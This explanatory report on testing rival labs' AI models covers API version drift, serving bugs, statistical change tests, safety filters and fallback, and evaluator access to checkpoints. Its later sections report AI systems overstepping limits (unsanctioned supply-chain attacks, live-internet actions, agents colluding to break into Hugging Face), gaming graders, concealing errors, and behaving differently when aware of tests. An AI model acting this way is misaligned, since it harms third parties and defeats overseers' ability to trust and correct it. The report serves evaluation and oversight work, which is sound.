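The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

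On 25 August a faulty setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that did not belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or a program might contain an obvious error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A separate change to the code that picks each token triggered a hidden compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

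The tests in the 2025 exercise were finished by then, so these bugs did not affect them. But the two reports came out on 27 August, and a reader who used Anthropic's own API that day to try to reproduce Anthropic's or OpenAI's results for the two Claude models would have done so during the token fault.

Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that the server that handles one request will probably handle the follow-ups too. If the routing bug sent the first request of a 16-turn conversation to the wrong server, it would tend to spoil the whole conversation. Faulty replies would therefore be clustered, and a tester who treated every reply as an independent sample would be too confident in the result.

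The effects also varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect outside platforms.

Anthropic had far better access than any outside tester and still took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations did not detect the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. On 12 September, Anthropic promised a full explanation in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. It published the explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared. Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025) reports that Anthropic had previously disclosed that serving bugs affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

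Users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening its models at busy times. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but the dates and percentages in the postmortem make it more credible than a bare denial.

### Four causes, and what each does to an old result

These cases have different remedies, so it helps to keep their causes apart.

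| Cause | What happens | Example | Can a tester rerun the old test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved alias | The owner points an undated name at a newer version | OpenAI's "chat-latest" | Yes, if the older version has a name of its own |
| Replaced snapshot | A dated name starts to lead to another version | Gemini 2.5 Pro 03-25 | Only if another platform still serves the original |
| Altered serving | The weights stay the same, but compression, routing or code changes | Claude in August 2025 | Yes, once the owner has undone the change |
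| Retirement | The owner stops offering the version | Gemini 2.5 Pro 05-06 | No |

Compression, usually called quantisation, means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. The published evidence of undisclosed compression concerns companies that host other developers' open models, whose weights anyone can download. It does not show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google compresses its own models without disclosing it.

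Retirement is the most final of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, which made research on them hard to reproduce. Google planned to withdraw the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro even sooner, after about six weeks, on 19 June 2025, according to an email that a customer reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* said that the old name later led to the general release instead of failing. A redirect is worse for a tester than an error message, because the test runs to the end on the wrong model rather than stopping at once. One developer in the main Gemini thread said he would rather find the service offline than spend hours working out why his application behaved differently.

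The whole 2025 exercise can be repeated only if OpenAI and Anthropic still offer all six models. Anyone planning a rerun should first check the companies' retirement notices for each model. If one model were retired, the others could still be tested, but the comparisons that included it could not be rerun. Its saved transcripts would still prove that a behaviour occurred, but nobody could run the model again to estimate more precisely how often.

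### How to compare two sets of replies

A tester who suspects a change can compare sets of replies. Many later studies build on the method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts and a reference. For an open model, the reference can be a copy running on the tester's own machines. For a closed model it has to be the same API at an earlier date.
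2. The tester collects the same number of replies from the reference and from the API under test, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 from each side.
3. Replies to the same prompt are compared in pairs, and each pair gets a point for every position where the two have the same token. This score is the kernel, written k. Pairs that answer different prompts score zero.
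4. From these scores the tester computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. The tester works out how often a distance this large would turn up by chance.

If p and p′ are two replies from the reference, q and q′ are two from the API, and E means the average over all such pairs, the distance is:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Suppose there is only one prompt and the replies are 50 tokens long. Two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies match at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. (Gao and colleagues rescale the scores, so their published distances are much smaller numbers.)

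To judge whether a distance of 8 is large, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

In simulations with known changes, mostly compression and hidden watermarks, the test caught the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts with 10 replies per prompt. It was much less likely to detect the mildest compression, which halves the precision of the weights. It detected additional training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. This suggests that retraining a model for one purpose often changes its replies to unrelated prompts, which is encouraging for safety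 testers. Swapping in a different model was the easiest change to detect. The test caught every swap except some between closely related Llama models, which it caught about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then used the test on 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if its outputs matched those of either the full-precision or the half-precision weights, and 11 of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although this distance measures only how much the outputs differ, not whether they are worse. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that Together had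 no advance knowledge of the work.

The test is less informative for a closed rival model because the only reference is an earlier sample from the same API. A tester who did not save enough replies earlier cannot run it later. A positive result shows that something changed between the two dates, but not what changed or whether the change affects safety. Even on coding problems with checkable answers, the distance between samples was only moderately related to the change in accuracy. A negative result covers only the prompts the tester used, so it makes sense to draw them from the safety test itself.

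### Newer tests, and which ones work on a closed model

Many newer methods need a copy of the model, so testers can't use them on Claude or GPT-6 Astra. For example, the rank-based uniformity test compares one API reply with about 100 replies from a local copy, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. If the two models are the same, the API's reply should be equally likely to have any rank among the local ones. The test also needs the local model's token probabilities.

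Honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways, so a sensitive test can raise false alarms. Gao and colleagues met this problem when they had to accept two levels of precision, and *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses it. In trials on real providers of two model families, its test stayed within its false-alarm limit at all 26 honest endpoints and detected substitution at a 10% rate with a few hundred requests. The test scores replies on the tester's own machine. It might still miss a fault like Anthropic's routing bug in its early weeks, when the bug affected 0.8% of requests, because a sample of 300 would contain only two or three affected requests.

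Other methods need only the API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the token probabilities that some APIs return, so its method can't be used on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return them. The paper also notes that some methods for identifying a model from its style are deliberately designed to ignore small changes, so that they still recognise the model after an update. Such a method can correctly identify the model behind an API but miss a change in its safety training.

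*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method closer to what a safety tester needs. The method repeatedly sends the same ordinary-language prompts to an endpoint and looks for changes in the replies. The paper also describes an alternative called B3IT, which first searches each endpoint for "border inputs", prompts where two or more next tokens are almost equally likely. A slight change in the model can change which token it produces for these prompts. Unlike the fixed prompts, which work on any endpoint, B3IT needs a new search for each one.

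*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, where models are likely to differ, and tests this method on 16 production endpoints from eight model families. Each reference was recorded with the provider fixed and automatic rerouting switched off, because OpenRouter, the marketplace used, might otherwise have sent some requests to a different company's servers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares replies from relays, which resell access to other companies' models, with those from the official API. This would help a tester who reaches a rival's model through a reseller, but it cannot show whether the official model has changed, because it takes the official API as the standard.

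### How many runs it takes to see a change in a rate

This kind of test can show that the system has changed. To learn whether a particular behaviour has become more common, the tester has to measure how often it occurs on both dates, which takes more runs than most people expect.

Take the invented company accounts from earlier, where a model may hide a loss from its managers. Suppose it does so in 9% of runs in June, and the tester wants to know whether the rate has risen to 15% by September. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of runs needed on each date is:

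n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.09)² ≈ 456

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much results vary by chance at the two rates, and the last term is the square of the difference the tester hopes to detect. A slightly different version of the formula, which pools the two rates, gives 460.

With 100 runs on each date, the tester would detect a rise from 9% in June to 15% in September only about a quarter of the time. Even if the tester counted exactly 9 cases in June and 15 in September, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 19% of the time with no change in the rate. The rate would have to rise to about 23% for 100 runs to be enough.

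OpenAI ran each of its 13 scheming settings 100 times per model in the 2025 exercise. With so few runs, anyone who repeated the tests later would usually miss a rise from 9% to 15% in a single setting. If they checked all 13 settings separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there would be a 49% chance that at least one seemed to have changed when none had, assuming the settings are independent.

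A tester cannot collect more June runs in September, so it helps to collect more than necessary at the start. If the June rate were known exactly, about 206 runs in September would be enough, instead of 460. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true if the API uses sticky routing.

Comparing whole replies is cheaper because each reply holds much more information than a yes or no. A tester could save 250 ordinary replies with each safety test, then compare them with a new batch before paying for hundreds more safety runs. If the replies have changed, the old rate may no longer hold, and a full rerun is worth paying for.

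### What dated names and logs can prove

A dated model name is only as reliable as its owner's promise about it. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a name stay the same, but the 2025 bugs show that much can go wrong even if it keeps that promise. Google did not promise even fixed weights for its preview names.

The most useful thing for a tester to log is the model name the API returns, because it may differ from the one requested. A mismatch exposed the Gemini redirect, and it can also show that a developer has passed a request to another model for safety reasons. A matching name is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the model's owner supplies it. During Anthropic's bugs, the right model was running on misconfigured servers, so the returned name would probably have looked correct throughout. For this reason, the developer who investigated Vertex AI also compared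 the outputs instead of relying on the name alone.

Full logs also let a tester use information that comes out later. Anthropic's postmortem gave the dates, models and platforms for each bug. A tester who had logged the date, model, platform, settings and complete reply for every Sonnet 4 run could, in September, have set aside the runs made through Anthropic's own API between 25 August and 2 September and repeated them. The tester still could not have told which of those runs had gone wrong, apart from the few with stray Thai or Chinese characters.

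## One model sold with different safeguards: Claude Fable and Mythos, and GPT-6 Astra

A fixed API name can lead to different systems on different days, and Anthropic has also sold one model under two names. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes its description of them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". They have identical weights but differ in the filters Anthropic puts around them and in who may use them.

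A competitor that tests Claude through the public API therefore gets one score for the weights and filters together. The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can compare the public version with UK AISI's results for a pre-release version tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

### Who can use Fable and who can use Mythos

Any customer can use Fable 5.1. Its extra filters cover fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help both defenders and attackers. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in these fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a verification programme for the life sciences already relaxes the biology filters, and one for cybersecurity will soon do the same for the cyber filters. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported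 that only certain US organisations had access at launch. Anthropic began selling its models this way in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also shared one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A competitor's safety team would not fit easily into either programme, because it would want to test the model in invented situations and publish the results. The team could reach Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all Claude Enterprise customers. But that product only scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs, and a tester would have little control over the model's role, instructions or tools.

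### What the filters hide from a Fable tester

Fable's cyber filter has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A classifier, a separate language model, then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. If it does, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

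In Anthropic's own cyber tests, the filter fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did, and it published no separate cyber scores for Fable. It tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off instead. In one test of writing working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 131. A competitor who ran the same test on Fable would probably conclude that Anthropic's strongest hacking model was about as good as Opus 4.8. This would be accurate for Fable with its filter on but would greatly understate what the underlying model can do.

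The filters also prevent testers from seeing whether the model would have refused by itself. Anthropic ran its main behavioural audit on Mythos 5.1, with about 4,100 investigations per model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, and more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. Someone testing Fable for the same weakness would lose many of the most relevant conversations to the classifier.

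Outside the filtered fields, though, results from Fable should carry over to Mythos because the two share weights. In its honesty tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when a system prompt asked it to say something it knew was false but judged harmless. The cyber and biology filters shouldn't interfere with a prompt about faked moon landings, so a competitor could check this result on Fable.

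The system card uses the name "Mythos 5.1" for more than one configuration. One passage describes the model as having no safeguards, but for a later test of the complete system, Anthropic ran it with every classifier except the cyber ones. A vetted customer who tries to reproduce a published result should therefore check which safeguards Anthropic used.

### What "fallback" means on Claude

When a classifier blocks a request on Anthropic's API, another Claude model can answer it instead. This fallback is off by default. Customers can turn it on by accepting Anthropic's recommended replacement for each type of request or by listing up to three models. Overloaded servers and refusals that the model writes itself don't trigger it. Anthropic recommends no replacement for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, so those stay refused.

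In the Claude apps, blocked requests fall back to another model by default. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and requests for offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the API checks work the same way, a document that a tester planted in a scenario could trigger them even if the tester's own message was harmless.

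If a tester turns on fallback, a single transcript can contain text from more than one model. When a reply is blocked during streaming, the replacement model continues from the text already written, but if the reply isn't being streamed, it starts over without that text. In both cases the API removes Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning, so the replacement can't read it. OpenAI's reasoning models also lost their earlier reasoning in Anthropic's 2025 tests, but that was caused by Anthropic's own tools. Later turns that go straight to the replacement have no marker for the switch, because no model declined them, so a tester can detect it only by checking the record of which model answered.

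With fallback off, the tester still has to tell classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. The stop reason is not enough, because the model's own refusals can also arrive as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A script therefore has to check both the stop reason and the reply text, or it will miss either the blocks or the refusals written as text.

Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a safeguard against use in developing advanced AI models, and customers could not tell when it had acted. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) the next day that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The safeguard matters more to a competitor than to most customers. Some safety tests place a model inside a simulated AI company to see whether it sabotages research,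 and their tasks look a lot like AI development. Anyone who ran such a test on Fable 5 in its first days could not have known whether poor work came from the model or the safeguard.

### Whether OpenAI rerouted requests, and whether it told customers

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. Customers couldn't tell from the published policy whether a particular answer came from GPT-5.2, and about notifying them OpenAI wrote only that it was working to refine its notifications. By the end of April, users saw a notice when a request was rerouted, according to a developer's blog (Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*).

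OpenAI describes a different procedure for its later GPT-5.6 models. Some cyber and biology requests take longer because they need additional safety checks, and the customer sees a message offering a retry on a faster and possibly less capable model. The customer chooses whether to switch, so a tester who reads the messages will know about it. An automated test that accepts the offer without logging it will mix results from two models.

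The two companies' defaults compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the extra filters cover | Cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, extraction of reasoning, some other harmful uses | Cybersecurity and biology, plus a monitor for misaligned tool use by Astra |
| A blocked API request | A refusal, usually with a category; another Claude model answers if the customer has asked for fallback | A delay or withheld answer, sometimes with an offer to retry on another model; repeated flags can limit the account |
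| A blocked request in the company's own products | Automatic switch to an Opus model, with a notice | Rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, later an offer to retry |
| Who can get looser filters | Vetted customers in the life sciences, and soon in cybersecurity | Vetted customers in cybersecurity |
| What those customers use | The same weights | In some cases a retrained model |

Neither company lets an ordinary customer switch off the cyber or biology filters. OpenAI grants approval only for a particular combination of person or service, workspace or project, model, and product, so a tester approved for one project could get different results in another project at the same company.

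The last row of the table affects what a tester can infer. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive about security work. Its behaviour doesn't show what the ordinary GPT-5.4 would do without filters, because the extra training changed the model. Mythos and Fable allow a much cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards.

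GPT-6 Astra also has a safeguard that is part of the model but depends on the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can be stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI flags a safety tester's account halfway through a test, Astra responds more cautiously to the later prompts than to the earlier ones, and the tester may see only that the refusal rate has gone up.

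### How a filter can reverse a ranking

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of two companies' models. Model A complies with 20% of them, but a filter stops 90% of its harmful answers. Model B complies with 5% and has no filter. The tester sees 20 of A's 200 harmful answers and all 50 of B's, so A appears to comply with 2% of requests and B with 5%. The tester ranks A as the safer model, although without its filter A is four times as likely as B to comply.

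In general:

visible rate = compliance rate × (1 − share of harmful answers stopped)

With these two models, the order reverses once A's filter stops more than 75% of its harmful answers. A tester can't work out the model's compliance rate or the filter's block rate from the visible rate alone. They would also see 2% from a model that complies 4% of the time behind a filter that stops half of its harmful answers, or from one that complies 40% of the time behind a filter that stops 95%.

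Labels on blocked replies, such as Anthropic's refusal categories, may let testers separate the model's refusals from the filter's blocks, depending on where the filter acts. Suppose testers send 1,000 requests and receive 20 compliant replies. A filter on answers might have stopped 180 of the 200 compliant replies the model produced. A filter on requests might instead have stopped 900 requests before the model answered, leaving it to comply with 20 of the remaining 100. The model's true compliance rate is 20% in both cases.

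| | Filter on answers | Filter on requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 | 900 |
| Harmful answers that reach the tester | 20 | 20 |
| Rate over all 1,000 requests | 2% | 2% |
| Rate if the tester drops blocked cases | 2.4% | 20% |
| Rate if the tester counts blocked cases as compliance | 20% | 92% |

Each way of handling the blocks is accurate for one kind of filter and very wrong for the other. Dropping the blocked requests also works only if blocking is unrelated to how the model would have responded, which is unlikely, since filters are meant to catch the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's API shows whether a block came before any output or partway through a reply, which helps, but a partial reply doesn't prove that the rest would have been harmful.

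Fallback can reverse the comparison again. If the 900 blocked requests go to an older model that complies 10% of the time, it adds 90 harmful answers to the 20 from model A. The visible rate becomes 11%, and model B looks safer once more. The 90 answers may be less dangerous because the older model is less capable, but they count equally in the rate.

Anthropic found a mild version of this in Fable 5.1. When it repeated its behavioural audit with the classifiers and fallback switched on, using about 720 investigations per model, several scores got slightly worse. The fallback models were less well aligned than Fable, so conversations that had moved to them went a little worse. Anthropic pointed out that these models were also less able to give dangerous help, and that such low misuse scores mostly reflected a willingness to give slight help. A filter can therefore reduce serious misuse while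 slightly worsening scores on other measures.

A small change of order has also appeared in published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of models working in realistic office software, where they might make unauthorised purchases or leak data. Without extra instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna caused a bad outcome in 19.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%. OpenAI then added its confirmation policy, which is on by default for users and instructs the model when to get the user's approval. Luna's rate fell to 7.2% and Sol's to 8.0%, which reversed their order, but the gaps before and after were both under one percentage point and could be chance. The policy more clearly reduced Astra's lead. Sol's rate was about five and a half times Astra's without the policy and less than three times with it, because the instructions helped Sol much more.

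### Astra with its cyber classifiers off

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software that the target depends on. Astra was working on a security challenge in a fully simulated environment, so no real software was at risk. Without being asked, it attacked software outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

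AISI tested a pre-release Astra without the classifiers OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. A competitor running the same scenario on the public version would face those classifiers and the monitor that can end a conversation when an agent seems to have gone seriously wrong. The competitor would probably record very few completed attacks, and could not tell whether Astra had refrained from attacking or OpenAI's safeguards had stopped it.

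Even with the classifiers off, Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the situation was not real. AISI considered this simulation awareness the main limitation. The system card, which gives AISI's early findings, reports that Astra often considered in its reasoning text whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about real situations. AISI could look into this because it had the raw reasoning, which customers do not get.

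In those early findings, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%. The system card came out on 3 September, while AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so the gap probably reflects different versions of the test or different ways of counting, rather than a change in Astra's behaviour.

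OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security problems and planted a tempting shortcut in nearby systems that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. This test also ran without production safeguards, so filters cannot explain why OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol and AISI found it worse. The scenarios differed, and OpenAI itself warned that finding no attacks on two planted services is weak evidence about other tasks. A competitor with unfiltered access to both models could still have found either one better behaved, depending on the scenario.

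Later in the year, AISI again tested OpenAI's models without their safeguards, this time to measure their ability. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged the missing safeguards but still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

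### Should testers examine the model or the guarded product?

OpenAI's response relies on the best argument for testing the product, which is that the product is what people use. A 20% compliance rate that no customer can reach is of limited use in deciding whether the public is at risk today. Anthropic repeated its audit with the filters on for the same reason, since it does not release its models without them.

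Some faults also exist only in the finished system. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the weaknesses seemed useless to attackers until the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Testing the model alone would have missed the flaws in the surrounding software, and conventional security reviewers could easily have dismissed them.

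One argument for testing the underlying model is that its filters are easy to change. Fable 5.1 lets customers search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filters restricted, and Anthropic expects to keep adjusting its classifiers. Each adjustment can make outside test scores for the filtered product out of date.

Filters can also fail. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and did not obtain a complete working attack from Fable alone. Anthropic still describes breaking them as extremely difficult but not impossible. In the earlier example, an attacker who found a reliable way around the filter would reach a model that complies 20% of the time, and the 2% figure would no longer apply.

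Vetted customers, outside evaluators and the developers' own staff already use these models with fewer filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in July 2026 AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Neither was on sale in the configuration that AISI used, so the safeguards on the public versions did not protect the people affected.

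For tests of propensity, there is a stronger case for testing the model itself than the product, because the purpose is to learn how the developer's training turned out, and a filter conceals that. The product is the right thing to test when the question is what anyone with a credit card can obtain. A competitor with ordinary API access can test the product but, in filtered fields, not the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI got closer to testing the model itself in 2025 by relaxing some filters for each other.

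OpenAI runs most of the system card's safety tests without its production safeguards, while Anthropic tests sometimes Fable and sometimes Mythos, noting which each time. A competitor's API result for Astra is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's published one, even if the prompts are the same. If the competitor's figure is lower, the filters may account for the whole difference. If it is higher, filters that work as intended are unlikely to be the cause, and the tester should first check the prompts, the scaffold and the judge model.

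## Internal checkpoints, and the evaluators who were let in to see them

Even if OpenAI or Anthropic switched off every filter for an outside tester, the tester would still be testing a finished model. By the time a developer releases a model through its API, it has saved many checkpoints, kept the training data and rewards, and often used unfinished versions internally. Some of the most worrying findings about AI models come from this earlier period, and the people who made them either worked for the developer or had its permission to investigate.

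During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw the model begin to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A customer might catch the released model concealing a mistake, but could not find out when the model began doing this or what it was being rewarded for at the time.

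Another finding comes from joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as this stage continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over users' instructions. Researchers can see such a trend only by comparing several checkpoints from the same run.

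### How awareness of being tested grew during training

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming. In an experimental training run, the model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers measured this by looking for signs in the model's reasoning that it thought it was being tested. They needed the raw reasoning and more than one checkpoint, neither of which is available to paying customers.

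A rise like this can make a model look better when its behaviour has not changed. Suppose a model hides a loss from its managers in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing, and in 2% when it thinks it is being tested. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the tester measures a rate of 19.6%. If it suspects a test in 20.6% of runs, the measured rate falls to 16.3%. At 90%, the measured rate would be 3.8%, and a tester who saw only the replies would probably report a large improvement.

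The 20.6% figure is also hard to interpret because it covers only what the model wrote down. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and then ignore it. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reported the researchers' warning that some training practices could make reasoning text less revealing and hide misalignment instead of removing it.

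Access to reasoning text does not solve the problem by itself. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo had seen high levels of test awareness in the model's reasoning and thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. Apollo learned from the reasoning text that its results were unreliable, which is useful, but not how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test.

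### Six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

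No rival could have reached that conclusion through an API. The break-in fits either motive, and the evidence that separates them is in OpenAI's records of what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another.

METR had real but brief access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. To read every item on the board in that time, each of the three would have had to read almost 3,900 a day, or about eight a minute over an eight-hour day.

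They used AI agents to do much of the analysis instead, and acknowledged that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are trying to do.

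The number of agents and messages is therefore more reliable than the finding about motive, because it can be recounted from the logs. The investigators had to infer motive from a large body of text, which they mostly used other models to read. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger word than METR's "seemed."

Experiments on the model could test the motive more directly. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, suggests training the model on invented documents until it believes that hacking outside companies now leads to an investigation and possibly its deletion, then checking whether it still attacks. Another proposed experiment would make the model believe that the grader rewards one action while a different action gets it deployed. Both experiments require training the model further. METR's six days of reading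 did not allow that, and API customers have even less access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is right about this incident, but a late test can still reveal the tendency behind one, as UK AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra did. Apollo also had an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, since it was seeking to become one.

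### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model with no public name to request

At the end of September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI never put it on the public API, so rivals could not request it.

OpenAI's own tests worked as intended, because they found a fault and the company held the model back. But outsiders have only the company's account of the fault, so they cannot measure how often the model exceeded its scope, or whether it did so more often than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

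By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #197*, an issue of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, called the latest frontier model. Rivals can test Astra, but if it stays within its limits, they still won't know whether OpenAI removed the fault, trained the model to hide it better or contained it with a filter. Running the shelved model through the same scenarios would at least show what had changed.

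The case also points to a bias in cross-lab findings. Rivals can test only the models that a developer was willing to sell, so their samples leave out the worst results of its training. A good average across released models is therefore evidence about the developer's release decisions as well as its training.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a paper to which Apollo Research contributed. They argued that black-box tests make it hard to form a general understanding of a model from particular replies. Testers also cannot study the parts of a system separately, may get misleading results, and learn little about how to fix the problems they find. Apollo Research's summary of the paper, published in 2024 under the same title, calls for methods that look inside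 a model as well as at its replies.

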